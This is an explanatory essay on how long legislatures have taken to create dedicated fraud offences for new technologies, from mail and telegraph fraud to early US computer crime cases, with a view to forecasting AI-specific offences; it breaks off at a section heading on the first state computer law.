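# How long criminal law takes to name a new kind of fraud: historical lags and what they imply for AI offences

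## What counts as the start, the end and the length of a legal lag

Fraud is the crime of obtaining money or property by deception. Its basic forms are old, but the post, the telegraph, the telephone, the computer, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence that can imitate a face or a voice have each given swindlers a new way to reach victims or impersonate someone else. Prosecutors have usually met a new method with existing laws, and legislatures have often passed statutes naming it only years later, a delay known here as a legal lag. Past lags are evidence about when and how widely crimes defined by the use of AI will appear in law, but only if the people comparing them use the same kind of starting event and the same kind of ending event for each lag.

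### Old offences and their gaps

A fraud committed with a new tool is seldom legal, even before any statute mentions the tool. Most criminal codes contain technology-neutral offences, such as obtaining money by deception, which are defined by the conduct or the harm, whatever tool the offender uses. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Lyria Bennett Moses (2003) gives the example of murder, which is the same crime whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. She argues that in most instances the law has little catching up to do.

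American experience with computers mostly supports her view. *State Computer Crime Statutes* (Nugent, 1991), a survey for the US National Institute of Justice, found that prosecutors had been winning computer cases under the ordinary laws of embezzlement, larceny and fraud. In one Missouri case, a man used another person's bank card to take $800 from a cash machine, and the state charged him with stealing by deceit. He argued that he had made no representation and that the bank had not relied on one. The court replied that a person can misrepresent by conduct as well as by words, and that a bank that programs its machine to pay on the right card and number relies on them as much as if it had approved each payment itself. If the judges had decided that only a human can be deceived, the same conduct would not have counted as stealing by deceit.

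Arguments like his sometimes succeed because courts read criminal statutes strictly and resolve real doubt about the wording in the defendant's favour. American lawyers call this the rule of lenity, which *Reconstructing the Rule of Lenity* traces to English judges who read death-penalty statutes narrowly. The usual modern justification is fair notice, the idea that people should be able to tell from the text which acts are crimes.

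The U.S. Supreme Court's *McBoyle v. United States* (1931) shows how far the principle can go. McBoyle had moved an aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, knowing it was stolen, and was sentenced to three years in prison under the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919. The Act covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes conceded that "vehicle" could etymologically include aircraft, but the Court reversed the conviction. He reasoned that the Act's wording makes ordinary readers think of something that moves on land, and that a court should not widen a crime on the guess that the legislature would have chosen broader words if it had thought of the case. Aeroplanes were already well known in 1919, so a statute that lists its targets can fail to cover even a familiar technology.

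Gaps also open inside general offences, because the prosecutor must prove every element separately. Larceny at common law has four: taking, carrying away, goods belonging to another, and intent to deprive the owner permanently. Computer time fits that list badly. Nugent found three cases in which the lack of a computer crime statute defeated the prosecution:

- In Virginia, a graduate student ran his thesis work on a university computer and charged the cost to various departments. The state's supreme court held that computer time was not "goods and chattels" and that nobody could carry it away.
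- In New York, a school board programmer used the board's computer for his own profit. The relevant offence protected business, commercial or industrial equipment, and the court held that the board's machine was not business equipment.
- In Indiana, a city employee kept records of his private sales venture on a computer that the city leased at a flat rate. The court assumed that computer use was property, but found that he had deprived the city of nothing.

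The three failed prosecutions are few compared with the successful ones, and statutory wording may not fully explain them. Nugent suspects that the judges were also reluctant to impose heavy penalties when no victim had lost a measurable amount of money. A federal court applying a statute that protected any "thing of value" upheld the indictment of a man accused of using a NASA computer for his own business.

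### What a legislature can add

A dedicated offence is a crime whose statutory definition names the technology or the new method. Unauthorised access to a computer is the standard example. An AI-specific offence is a dedicated offence whose definition names AI or synthetic media made to pass as real. A penalty enhancement raises the sentence for an existing crime when the offender uses a named tool, but does not create a new crime.

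Suppose fraud carries up to five years in prison. A statute that raises the maximum to seven years when the fraudster uses a cloned voice is a penalty enhancement, while one that makes it a crime to ask for money in a cloned voice creates a dedicated offence. An enhancement cannot close a gap like Virginia's, because if the conduct is not fraud, there is no sentence to raise. Counting enhancements as dedicated offences would make legislatures look quicker to define new crimes than they are.

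Some statutes are hard to classify because they name a new technology but keep the old crime. After the thesis case, Virginia's legislature first amended the larceny statute to include computer time and services, and only later passed a comprehensive computer crime law. People can reach different counts depending on whether they include amendments like this one. Nugent counts 49 of the 50 states as having some form of computer crime law in 1991. That includes Massachusetts, which then had only a reference to "electronically stored data" in its general larceny statute, so a count that required a separate crime would be 48.

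### The idea that law trails technology

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the general idea its best-known form in 1922 and called it cultural lag. He argued that inventions change the material conditions of life, and that the customs, institutions and laws that fitted the old conditions take time to adjust. He tested this mainly on compensation for industrial injuries. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue and show that the employer was at fault. This was tolerable when tools were simple and accidents rare, but became much less so as industry mechanised. Ogburn dated the need for a compensation system to between 1850 and 1870 and the American response to about 1915, a lag he put at about half a century.

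Ogburn based his end date on a count of state laws, but he had much weaker evidence for the start. He had no statistics of early accidents, so he took a fatality rate based on 1913 figures, roughly one death a year per thousand men, and applied it to the 3.5 million men in industry, transport and trade in 1870. He judged the resulting 3,500 deaths a year enough to warrant a law. That is an opinion about when legislatures should have acted, and a reader with a different opinion would get a different lag from the same history. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* notes that critics faulted his concept of lag for its subjectivity, and attributes its long popularity to its letting social criticism pass for objective measurement.

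Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the modern version of legal lag the pacing problem. He told ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that it arises where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". A statute meant to last twenty years, for a technology nobody yet understands, could be obsolete in six months, so he does not conclude that legislatures should simply write statutes faster.

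Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, had already objected to the picture of a race between law and technology, which treats both as things at a measurable stage of progress. She divides the difficulty into four distinct problems:

- **A need for special laws.** The technology makes possible some new conduct that people want to ban, restrict or encourage.
- **Uncertainty.** Nobody can say with confidence how an existing rule applies to the new conduct.
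- **Poor targeting.** An existing rule catches new conduct that it should leave alone, or misses conduct that it should catch.
- **Obsolescence.** The reason for an old rule has disappeared, or enforcing it has become too costly.

Only some of these problems call for a new crime. The cash-machine case was a problem of uncertainty, and a court settled it without the legislature. The Virginia case was a problem of targeting, and the legislature had to act. Obsolescence may call for repeal. So if a dedicated offence took ten years to arrive, offenders might have gone free in that time, or the old law might have worked well enough that nobody bothered to add to it. It is impossible to tell which from the date of the statute. Legislatures also pass dedicated offences where no gap exists. *The Scope and the Nature of Computer Crimes Statutes* (2010), which would reserve new offences for conduct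 unique to computers, reports that some countries criminalised acts their penal codes already covered and so created conflicts between provisions.

In her 2003 article, Bennett Moses favours letting judges adapt the common law in some circumstances, because they can extend a precedent by analogy, whereas a statute is tied to its wording. This argument is weaker for crime than for other fields. Most of her examples come from civil law, and in the New York case above, the judges wrote that the court "may not create an offense". When an old criminal statute does not cover new conduct, the legislature has to change the law, which is why the dates of statutes are worth collecting.

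### Where to start the clock

**The technology becomes available.** Choosing the year for this start takes judgment. Rosenblatt and Singer (2026), in *How Long Does It Take For Copyright Law To Catch Up*, measured the lag for six technologies that changed how music reaches the public. They started each count when the components of a mass medium were in place. That was a sensible choice, because the underlying invention can be decades older. Rosenblatt and Singer point out that artificial neural networks, the basis of generative AI, date from the late 1950s. An AI fraud statute passed in the 2020s has a lag of more than sixty years if the count starts there, but a few years if it starts when ordinary people could cheaply clone a voice.

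**The first recorded crime** is closer to the harm, but somebody has to notice a fraud, report it and recognise the method before it enters any record. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about robots and other AI systems that act physically, separates observational lag from institutional lag and proposes tracking them with measures such as reporting latency and institutional response time. Measuring from the first recorded crime leaves out most of the observational lag.

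One possible starting point is the first failed prosecution or public scandal. A failed prosecution shows that the old law had a real gap, but many histories do not contain one. Virginia's does, but Nugent found that failed prosecutions did not prompt the computer crime statutes elsewhere, and could name little that did beyond widespread publicity about potential problems. Scandals are easier to find, but a historian who already knows the date of the statute can nearly always pick one shortly before it, which makes the lag look short.

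A legal lag can be measured from the first bill, which legislative records usually date exactly. But this measure leaves out the years before any legislator took up the subject, which may be most of the delay.

A lag used for forecasting must also start with an event that people can recognise when it happens, such as a bill or a court's refusal to convict. The moment when a technology "became available" is often clear only in retrospect.

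### Where to stop it

The earliest possible end of a lag is the first dedicated offence in any jurisdiction under study, which gives the first-adopter lag. The national lag ends when a given country's national law first includes a dedicated offence. In a federation such as the United States, the two can differ by years because states write most criminal law and one may act long before Congress. A third possible end is the year in which half of a fixed group of jurisdictions has the offence. This measures diffusion, the spread of a type of law from the first adopter to the others. The group has to stay fixed because adding or dropping members moves the halfway point.

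In Ogburn's own material, the length of the lag depends heavily on the end point chosen. Germany had workers' compensation in 1884. No American state had such a law in force before 1910; 22 of the 48 had one by 1915, and 29 by 1916. Counting from 1870, the lag is 14 years to the first adopter anywhere and about 45 to half of the American states. Rosenblatt and Singer use an even later end point, the last significant legal development affecting each technology, so their shortest lag, 8 years, is not comparable with the time to a first statute.

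Each of these ends also needs a rule for whether to count from a law's passage or its entry into force. The choice hardly matters for Florida's computer crime law, the first in any American state, which passed in 1978 and took effect on 1 August that year. It matters more for the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that requires its parties to criminalise unauthorised access to computers, which opened for signature on 23 November 2001 and entered into force on 1 July 2004. Passage is the better date for measuring how fast legislatures react, but entry into force matters more to prosecutors, who ordinarily cannot apply a new crime to earlier conduct. A law may also be held unconstitutional after it passes, as was the limited compensation law that Maryland enacted in 1902.

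An invented example shows the possible start and end dates of a lag. A machine that copies signatures perfectly goes on sale in 1900. The first recorded fraud using it occurs in 1915, and in 1920 a court acquits a user because the forgery statute covers only handwriting. A legislator introduces the first bill in 1928. One state creates a dedicated offence in 1930, the national legislature does the same in 1936, and half of the states have the offence by 1940.

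| Clock starts at | First offence anywhere (1930) | National offence (1936) | Half of the states (1940) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine on sale (1900) | 30 years | 36 years | 40 years |
| First recorded fraud (1915) | 15 years | 21 years | 25 years |
| First failed prosecution (1920) | 10 years | 16 years | 20 years |
| First bill (1928) | 2 years | 8 years | 12 years |

A writer can report the same legal lag as 2, 10 or 40 years without factual error, depending on which start and end dates they choose, and can therefore make legislatures look quick or slow. Comparing a 2-year lag for one technology with a 40-year lag for another would not show whether lawmaking has sped up.

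### Unfinished cases and base rates

A base rate is how often, or how fast, an outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster judges similar enough to be informative. If dedicated offences followed six of eight past technologies within ten years, the base rate for a dedicated offence within ten years is 75%.

Statisticians call a case censored if it is still open when observation ends. In November 1991 Vermont still had no computer crime provisions, so its lag, counted from Florida's law, was known only to be at least thirteen years. Dropping censored cases biases the result, because the slowest jurisdictions are the most likely to be unfinished. If two states have lags of 5 and 10 years and a third still has no law after 13, the two finished cases average 7.5 years, but the average of all three must exceed 9.3. One way to keep the unfinished cases in the calculation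 is to use hazard rates, the chance per year that a law appears where none yet exists.

Choosing the reference class can introduce a similar bias, because the technologies that come to mind when people discuss legal lag are mostly those that got their own statutes. Bennett Moses mentions the electric can opener, which required no change in the law. Presumably many tools useful to swindlers also required none because ordinary fraud law covered them, but nobody keeps a list of these. A base rate drawn only from technologies that got a statute estimates how long a statute takes if one is passed, so the probability that one is passed has to be estimated separately.

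## Mail, telegraph and telephone fraud in the United States

Mail fraud is the federal crime of using the post to carry out a scheme to defraud. Congress created it in 1872, and in 1952 copied most of its wording into a second crime, wire fraud, which covers telegrams, telephone calls and broadcasts. Both statutes came long after Americans got a post office in 1775 and an electric telegraph in 1844, but those gaps overstate how slowly the law responded. The request that led to the mail fraud statute dates from 1866, and by 1862 several states had made it a crime to send a fraudulent telegram.

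### The solicitor's letter

Congress passed the 1872 mail fraud statute with no committee report and very little debate, and lawyers long assumed nobody could recover its origins. Abrams (2021), in *Uncovering the Legislative Histories of the Early Mail Fraud Statutes*, reconstructed them from Post Office papers, earlier bills and the debate on a neighbouring section. His account begins on 16 February 1866, when Joseph Ware, solicitor of the Post Office Department, wrote in support of a bill against fraudulent lotteries and "gift enterprises", which promised prizes to people who sent in money.

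Ware described a New York firm that collected the names of rural people, posted circulars to them and received money every day. When a customer complained that nothing had come back, the firm replied either that it had never received the money or that it had already posted the package, so the customer blamed the Post Office. Hundreds of complaints reached the postmaster at Brooklyn, and answering them took up a lot of clerks' time.

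He also pointed to a gap in the old law. Under the state laws against obtaining money by false pretences, he wrote, nobody could be convicted for taking money on a promise and then failing to keep it. Selling a brass watch as gold involved a lie about a fact, while taking five dollars for a prize the seller never meant to send was only a broken promise. Ware thought cheap postage made the business possible. Newspaper advertisements would have cost the swindlers far more and might have exposed them to prosecution in some states.

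Congress first responded in July 1868 with a law that achieved almost nothing. The law declared that it "shall not be lawful" to post letters or circulars about lotteries and similar enterprises, but it set no penalty. The original draft had included one, which Abrams thinks was taken out by supporters of lotteries, which had long raised money for state and local governments. The U.S. Postal Inspection Service, in its *History of the Mail Fraud Statute*, instead attributes the law's failure to vague wording and to an 1836 law that threatened postal workers with harsh penalties for unlawfully detaining letters. The two explanations are compatible, because without a criminal penalty the obvious way to enforce the ban was to hold letters back, which postal workers were afraid to do. Since the 1868 law set no penalty, it did not create a crime and cannot mark the end of the lag.

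### Two overlapping crimes in one Act

In March 1870 a Post Office committee that included Ware reviewed a draft postal code. It called the lottery section "a naked declaration" and urged Congress to use its full power against lottery swindlers. It also proposed widening the section to cover circulars for any scheme to defraud. But it proposed no penalty, perhaps because it expected Congress to remove the penalty again.

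Three months later John Farnsworth, who chaired the House committee on the post office, introduced the code with a new section, the mail fraud provision, which did carry a penalty. The House debated the lottery section on 7 December 1870. Brooks of New York persuaded the House to delete the power to detain circulars, which he regarded as spying on private letters. Another member, Sargent, then moved to strike out the whole section, arguing that it would have no effect. Farnsworth defended it with a digression about big-city swindlers, and Brooks responded by proposing a criminal penalty, which the House accepted.

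The Act of 8 June 1872 therefore contained two crimes with much the same coverage. Section 149 punished anyone who posted circulars about illegal lotteries or schemes to defraud the public. Section 301, the mail fraud provision, had three elements:

- The offender devised, or intended to devise, a scheme to defraud.
- The scheme depended on opening correspondence with someone through the post, or on inciting that person to write first.
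- The offender posted a letter, or collected one from a post office, in order to carry out the scheme.

The maximum penalty was a $500 fine and eighteen months in prison. Nobody had to lose any money.

Abrams argues that section 301 owed its existence partly to chance. If the lottery section had already carried a penalty in March 1870, he thinks, Farnsworth's committee would probably have seen no need for another crime. He infers this from the order of the documents, and admits he is speculating when he suggests that Ware helped draft section 301. Even if he is right, the accident barely affected the length of the lag, because section 149 would have made fraudulent circulars a crime in the same Act. It affected the breadth of the law much more. In 1911 the Supreme Court read section 149's words about schemes to defraud as covering only schemes that involved lotteries, partly because section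 301 already dealt with the others.

Abrams's other main finding is that the drafters of the mail fraud law wanted primarily to protect the post. Scholars had treated mail fraud as the first federal crime designed to help the states punish ordinary wrongdoing. Section 301 described the offender as "misusing the post-office establishment" and required judges to base the sentence especially on how much the scheme abused it. That fits Ware's letter, which emphasized the damage to the department's reputation and the burden on its staff.

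But the drafters protected the postal system rather weakly. Harm to it was considered at sentencing but was not an element of the crime, so prosecutors could charge schemes that had hardly affected the Post Office. Lottery swindles, which caused the Post Office the most trouble, soon disappeared from mail fraud cases because it was easier to convict someone under section 149 for posting lottery material than to prove a scheme to defraud.

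### The revisions of 1889 and 1909

In 1889 Congress added the "sawdust swindle" to the mail fraud statute. Swindlers sent circulars offering counterfeit money at a bargain price, and a victim who sent ten or twenty dollars received a box of sawdust or waste paper. Anthony Comstock, a postal inspector, reported more than 1,500 complaints in a year and a half. A House bill would have punished people who offered imitation money by post, but Comstock objected that the circulars seldom mentioned money and offered "green articles" or "paper goods" instead.

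Congress adopted the version he preferred, which wrote the swindlers' slang, including "green cigars", into the mail fraud statute, where it stayed until 1948. Yet Farnsworth had described the same swindle to the House in 1870 as an example of what section 301 would stop, and the words "any scheme or artifice to defraud" plainly covered it. Congress took nineteen years to name a method that was already criminal. The new text had some practical benefit because it also covered people who sold real counterfeits. A defendant could no longer escape a charge of selling counterfeit money by claiming he had only meant to cheat the buyer.

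The 1909 revision mattered much more. In 1901, a commission on the federal criminal laws had recommended that Congress drop the requirement of a plan to open correspondence by post. It cited a case in which a judge rejected a charge because the swindler had first reached his victim through a newspaper advertisement. Congress dropped the requirement, along with the words about misusing the post office and the instruction to judges about sentencing. The new text expressly covered false promises, which dealt with Ware's complaint, and raised the maximum penalty to a $1,000 fine and five years in prison. From then on, a single letter was enough if the offender sent or received it to carry out the fraud.

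According to Abrams, this revision created the first purely auxiliary federal crime, one that backs up state law without protecting any federal interest. He found no evidence that legislators noticed. The printed bill showed new words in italics but did not mark deletions, and the senator in charge told his colleagues that the remaining changes needed no further explanation. The date of a law is little evidence of what legislators intended in a case like this, where Congress greatly widened a crime while apparently believing that it was tidying the text.

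### Telegraph crimes in France and the American states

People misused telegraphs for profit before the electric telegraph existed. France had an optical network from 1794, a chain of towers with movable arms that relayed official messages by sight. François and Joseph Blanc, brothers who speculated in government bonds at Bordeaux, wanted to know how prices had moved in Paris before the mail coach brought the news. From 1834 to 1836 they paid an operator at Tours to slip an extra signal into official messages. The operator followed it with the code for an error so that clerks at the far end would delete it. An accomplice watching a tower near Bordeaux could read the signal before then.

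A court at Tours acquitted the brothers of the main charge in 1837 because no law forbade what they had done. The French law of May 1837, passed mainly to secure the state's monopoly over telegraphs, then punished anyone who transmitted signals without authorisation with up to a year in prison and a fine of up to 10,000 francs. It applied whether or not the signal deceived or cheated anybody, so it created a telegraph offence but not a fraud offence.

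American legislatures also began by protecting the network. The Memphis lawyers Scott and Jarnagin, in *A Treatise upon the Law of Telegraphs* (1868), collected the state statutes of the time. Connecticut made it a crime to damage telegraph lines in 1848, four years after Samuel Morse opened his line between Washington and Baltimore. Illinois punished employees who suppressed or disclosed messages in 1849. Under a Maine law of 1852, an operator who falsified a message had to forfeit between $20 and $100, but the claimant recovered the money as a debt, so this was a civil penalty. Crimes of sending false messages came later:

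| Jurisdiction | Date | What the offender did |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | In force by 1860 | Sent false news by telegraph to injure someone or to speculate in goods |
| Illinois | 21 February 1861 | Sent any known falsehood by telegraph |
| Nevada Territory | 25 November 1861 | Sent a false or forged message, on the terms California later used |
| California | 18 April 1862 | Sent, delivered or supplied a false or forged message to injure, deceive or defraud |

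Pennsylvania also had such a crime by 1861. At least four other jurisdictions punished false telegrams before California did, though histories of telegraph crime usually start with California.

California is known for a different part of its 1862 Act. The historian Brian Hochman told Smithsonian Magazine, in *A Brief History of Surveillance in America*, that the state passed the earliest statute against wiretapping, which then meant reading other people's telegrams off the wire. According to Scott and Jarnagin, Nevada's Act of November 1861 also punished this. California may still have been the first state to do so, because Nevada was a territory until 1864.

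The first person convicted of wiretapping was D. C. Williams, a California stockbroker, in 1864. According to Hochman's account in the magazine, Williams listened in on corporate telegraph lines and sold what he heard to stock traders. Reason's *In The Listeners, Brian Hochman Details History of Eavesdropping*, a review of Hochman's book, says he used the information for his own trades. In both accounts he took true information and sent no false messages, so his case is not an early conviction for telegraph fraud. Legislative Intent Service's *Penal Code Section 631* (2025) traces the modern wiretapping offence to section 6 of the 1862 Act, while section 2 covered false messages.

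Other criminals soon took up the same business. Bunk's *The Wiretappers Who Invented a High-Tech Crime*, an extract from Hochman's book, describes George Crowdrey, a former Civil War signal clerk who plotted in 1867 to divert corporate cables and pass the contents to businessmen in Chicago. The telegraph was valuable to such people, as it had been to the Blancs, because it carried prices, and anyone who had the prices early could trade on them.

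Prosecutors did use the false-message offence, but the surviving appeals show that they still had to prove a dishonest purpose, even though the statute named the telegraph. In *People v. Devon* (1885), the California Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for sending a false telegram with intent to deceive and ordered a new trial, because the evidence showed that the recipient had not been fooled and that the sender had no idea he was deceiving him. Prosecutors in Los Angeles were still using the offence a generation later. *People v. Danford* (Shaw, 1910) dealt with the appeal of a man convicted of delivering a false telegram in December 1909. The crime survives as section 474 of the California Penal Code, which now also covers telephone messages.

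### The federal crime of wire fraud

President Truman signed the *Communications Act Amendments, 1952* on 16 July of that year. Almost all of the Act concerned broadcasting licences and the procedures of the Federal Communications Commission, the agency that regulates radio and wire communication, but section 18 created the crime of "fraud by wire, radio, or television". An offender had to devise or intend a scheme to defraud, or to obtain money or property by false pretences or promises. The offender also had to transmit writings, signs, signals, pictures or sounds by interstate wire, radio or television to carry out the scheme, or cause someone else to do so.

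The drafters of the 1952 wire fraud statute took the description of the scheme almost word for word from the 1909 mail fraud statute, leaving out the references to counterfeit money, and kept the maximum penalty of a $1,000 fine and five years in prison. As with mail fraud, the scheme did not have to succeed. The important difference was that the wire fraud statute covered only interstate transmissions, whereas a swindler could commit mail fraud by posting a letter to the next street. The Constitution gives Congress direct power over the post, but its power over private wires came from its authority to regulate commerce across borders.

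The wire fraud statute names its technologies, so it counts as a dedicated offence for the telegraph, telephone, radio and television. But the words "signs, signals, pictures, or sounds" describe nearly anything that a wire can carry, and prosecutors have since used the statute against computer criminals, cryptocurrency promoters and people who commit fraud with AI. It has worked much like a technology-neutral offence for later technologies, which has presumably reduced the pressure on Congress to name them.

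The first dispute over the statute's wording concerned the telephone. Prosecutors accused Phillip Rose of making an interstate call to obtain money by deception. He argued that the statute covered only radio and telegraph messages because it did not mention telephones. Judge Bratton (1955), writing for a federal appeals court in *Phillip Rose v. United States of America*, rejected the argument. He reasoned that a telephone call sends sounds over a wire, and that the statute punished people who did that across state lines in order to defraud. He accepted that Congress's primary purpose had been to prevent fraud by radio, but found no sign that it meant to exclude telephones.

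Rose's argument resembled the one that had worked for McBoyle, the aeroplane thief. But the vehicle theft statute listed the kinds of vehicle it covered, whereas Congress defined wire fraud by what was sent over the wire, regardless of the machines at either end.

The House Judiciary Committee, in *Fraud by Wire, Radio, or Television* (1956), described a California case in which the alleged swindler had telephoned Los Angeles from Mexico. He won dismissal of the charge because his call was international and therefore not "interstate". The Department of Justice asked Congress to close the loophole, which it said also protected fraudulent stock promoters who called American victims from Canada. In 1956, about a year after the case arose, Congress replaced "interstate" with "in interstate or foreign commerce".

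Repairs are not usually that fast. The commission that reported in 1901 had also identified a failed prosecution and proposed a simple deletion, but Congress took eight years to adopt it, as part of a revision of the entire criminal code. The 1956 bill, by contrast, dealt with one problem, had the support of the Department of Justice and met no objection from the other agencies consulted.

### Why Congress waited until 1952

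The House Judiciary Committee's *Amending title 18, United States Code, with respect to fraud by wire* (1951) shows that a federal crime was under consideration at least a year before the Act passed. It is less clear who first asked for one. Congress had no need to explain why it had not acted sooner, so the reasons for the delay must be inferred.

No federal statute of the period made it a crime to send a false telegram, but Congress was familiar with the technology. Between 1857 and 1866 it helped to pay for an Atlantic cable, authorised the president to seize telegraph lines during the Civil War, and allowed companies to build across public land. It also taxed telegrams under an Act of 1862, which set a $10 penalty for a telegraph company that accepted a message without a revenue stamp.

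State law probably explains part of the delay, since fraud was ordinarily a matter for the states and some had already dealt with false telegrams. Congress also had less reason to protect the telegraph than the post, because private companies owned the wires and received the complaints. If Abrams is right that the original mail fraud statute was meant to defend a federal institution, a telegraph statute would have had no equivalent institution to defend.

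This explanation is weak for the period after the First World War. The vehicle theft statute of 1919 shows that Congress was by then willing to punish an ordinary theft because the thief had crossed a state line. Congress could have treated a fraudulent interstate telegram the same way.

The breadth of the mail fraud offence seems the best explanation for the last few decades of the delay. After 1909 a prosecutor needed only one letter that helped to carry out the scheme, so a swindler who made his pitch by telephone and received a cheque by post had already committed a federal crime. Radio made it easier to reach thousands of people without posting anything, which would explain why Congress was thinking mainly of radio when it acted. If so, the delay mainly prevented prosecutions in cases where no useful letter existed, and nobody has counted those cases.

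### The length of the lags

The table gives the main lags, counted to the year each law passed unless otherwise stated. The telephone's starting year is that of Alexander Graham Bell's patent, and radio's is that of the first regular commercial broadcasts in the United States.

| Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| American post office founded (1775) | Federal mail fraud (1872) | 97 years |
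| Ware's letter (1866) | Federal mail fraud (1872) | 6 years |
| Mail fraud section introduced (1870) | Federal mail fraud (1872) | 2 years |
| Morse's telegraph line (1844) | Kentucky's false-message crime (in force by 1860) | 16 years at most |
| Morse's telegraph line (1844) | Illinois's false-message crime (1861) | 17 years |
| Morse's telegraph line (1844) | California's false-message crime (1862) | 18 years |
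| Morse's telegraph line (1844) | Federal wire fraud (1952) | 108 years |
| Telephone patent (1876) | Federal wire fraud (1952) | 76 years |
| Commercial radio (1920) | Federal wire fraud (1952) | 32 years |
| House committee report (1951) | Federal wire fraud (1952) | 1 year |

For the telegraph, the first-adopter lag is at most 16 years and the national lag is 108. The national figure is accurate but easy to misread, because Congress did not spend a century working towards a telegraph crime. When it did legislate, it was mostly worried about radio, for which the lag was 32 years. The first-adopter figure is also limited, because it reflects only one early state. According to Scott and Jarnagin's survey, about seven of the 37 states had false-message crimes in 1868, 24 years after Morse's line opened. That count includes Iowa, whose law covered only telegraph employees who deliberately sent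 a message wrongly.

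## Computer intrusion in the American states and Congress

Computer intrusion means entering or using a computer without permission. Florida passed the first American state law against it in 1978, and by 1990 every state except Vermont had a computer crime law. Congress took up the subject in 1977 but passed no law until 1984, and that law protected little besides government computers and financial records. Prosecutors had been bringing computer cases since at least 1966, mostly as fraud or theft, and they usually won.

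### The earliest cases

Most early figures on computer crime come from Donn Parker, a researcher at the Stanford Research Institute who collected reports of what he called computer abuse. *The History of Hacking* (2011), an anonymous blog post, cites Parker in dating the first recorded case to 1958. It says the first federal prosecution for an identified computer crime was in Minneapolis in 1966, over altered bank records. *Criminals con the computer*, a 1974 newspaper article, describes what must be the same case. A 21-year-old programmer had altered a bank's cheque-processing program with a "patch" that even a specialist would struggle to find.

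The lag is better measured from 1966, because that date marks a prosecution and Parker's files contained much that was not crime. John Taber, a systems programmer at IBM, checked the institute's published figures and read more than seventy of its raw case files for *On Computer Crime (Senate Bill S. 240)* (1978). He was arguing against a bill that relied on this material. The institute had collected 381 incidents worldwide up to 1975 but had verified only 77, and Parker reported that two of those had turned out to be fictitious. Sixty-six incidents were physical attacks on machines, including four shootings. Taber estimated that about 210 of the 381 were real crimes.

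### Convictions under older laws

Nugent found that federal prosecutors often charged mail or wire fraud where a state prosecutor would have charged larceny, embezzlement or ordinary fraud. Computers constantly produced the interstate transmissions that wire fraud requires. Two airline employees in Pittsburgh who pocketed cash fares and then voided the tickets committed a federal crime because the printer that issued the tickets was connected to a mainframe in Kansas City. A Brooklyn shopkeeper's 267 false sales on counterfeit credit cards were wire fraud because the computerised card checks went over interstate telephone lines.

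Sometimes the charge had little to do with the defendants' main wrongdoing. Employees of the computer maker Sperry Univac used a great deal of company computer time to produce sheet music for their own business. Prosecutors charged them with mail fraud because their business partner had mailed advertising brochures. Kalat writes in *Nervous System*, a history column on cybersecurity, that there would have been no case if the brochures had disclosed whose computers did the work.

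Courts could also apply existing state theft laws to computer programs. A Texas man stole 59 programs and tried to sell them to one of his employer's clients for $5 million. He argued that a program was not a physical thing and so could not be stolen. The Texas theft statute defined property to include "all writings of every description" that had an ascertainable value, and the court readily held that this included programs.

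The difficulty in the cases that supporters of new laws cited as near misses was usually the limit of federal power. In *United States v. Jones*, a man fed false records into a Canadian company's computer so that it printed cheques payable to his sister in Maryland. A federal judge threw out the charge against her because he considered the cheques forgeries made in a foreign country. An appeals court reversed the ruling, and she was later convicted. Taber noticed that in 1979 the sponsor of the federal bill was still citing the case as a government defeat.

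A man named Seidlitz dialled into a former employer's computer and copied confidential software. Two of his roughly fifty calls crossed a state line. Roger Olsen of the Department of Justice said at a 1982 hearing, printed as the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984), that without those two calls there would have been no basis for a federal prosecution, and only a law on the theft of trade secrets might have applied.

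### Three missing elements

Nugent found three prosecutions that failed for lack of a computer crime statute. All three concerned insiders who had used an institution's computer for their own work, and each case lacked a different element of the offence.

In *Lund v. Commonwealth* (Anson, 1977), the Virginia Supreme Court reversed the grand larceny conviction of Charles Lund, a doctoral student in statistics at Virginia Polytechnic Institute. Lund needed a lot of computer time for his thesis, which his adviser had neglected to arrange. Each authorised user had an account number and a key to a matching post-office box. Lund had seven keys belonging to other people, including one hidden in his sock. The computer centre found $5,065 in unauthorised charges to those accounts and estimated that he might have used more than $26,000 of computer time in all. Four faculty members testified that he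 would have been given the time, or probably would have, if he had asked properly. The trial judge had given him a two-year suspended sentence.

Virginia's larceny law did not cover computer time, which did not count as "goods and chattels". Its law on false pretences did not cover it either, because that law applied only to money and property that could be the subject of larceny. Neither statute mentioned unauthorised use. The state relied instead on the print-outs, arguing that they were worth what they had cost to produce, but the director of the computer centre had testified that they were worth no more than scrap paper.

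This gap was older than computers. Anson relied on a 1927 New York decision in which the court held that using another's spinning machinery without permission was not larceny. He also noted that New York, New Jersey and California had since made it a crime to obtain labour or services by deception. A technology-neutral offence of that kind might have been enough to convict Lund. Virginia's legislature took roughly this course when it amended its larceny law. Annunziata (2008) explains in *Eckle Gladey Penley, Jr. v. Commonwealth of Virginia* that the legislature also responded to Lund's case with several related provisions, one of which covers electricity, gas and telephone service.

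The prosecution of the school board programmer in *People v. Weg* failed under New York's law on stolen services, which Anson had cited as an example. The relevant section covered only "business, commercial or industrial equipment". Nugent reports that the court concluded from the section's context and history that the legislature had meant to protect equipment in commercial use. The section did not cover the school board's computer because the board did not rent it to outsiders. The court noted that Illinois had already made unauthorised computer use a crime and that New York could do the same.

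In *State v. McGraw* (Prentice, 1985), the missing element was an intent to deprive. A jury convicted Michael McGraw, the Indianapolis employee with the private sales business, on two of nine counts of theft. The trial judge dismissed the case, an appeals court reinstated the verdicts, and the Indiana Supreme Court sided with the trial judge, asking "Who was deprived of what?" Besides the city's flat fee, it pointed out that the storage was reusable and that the machine served all its terminals at once without reaching its limit. Justice Prentice compared McGraw to a mechanic who borrows his employer's hammer. Justice Pivarnik dissented, arguing that time and use are the core of a computer's value and that McGraw had taken both.

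Prentice also noted that Indiana had a lesser offence, criminal conversion, which punished unauthorised control of another person's property and did not require an intent to deprive. He wrote that the evidence justified a conviction for conversion at most. McGraw may therefore have gone free partly because the prosecutor chose the wrong charge, so his case is weaker evidence than Lund's of a gap in the law.

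### The Flagler fraud and the first state law

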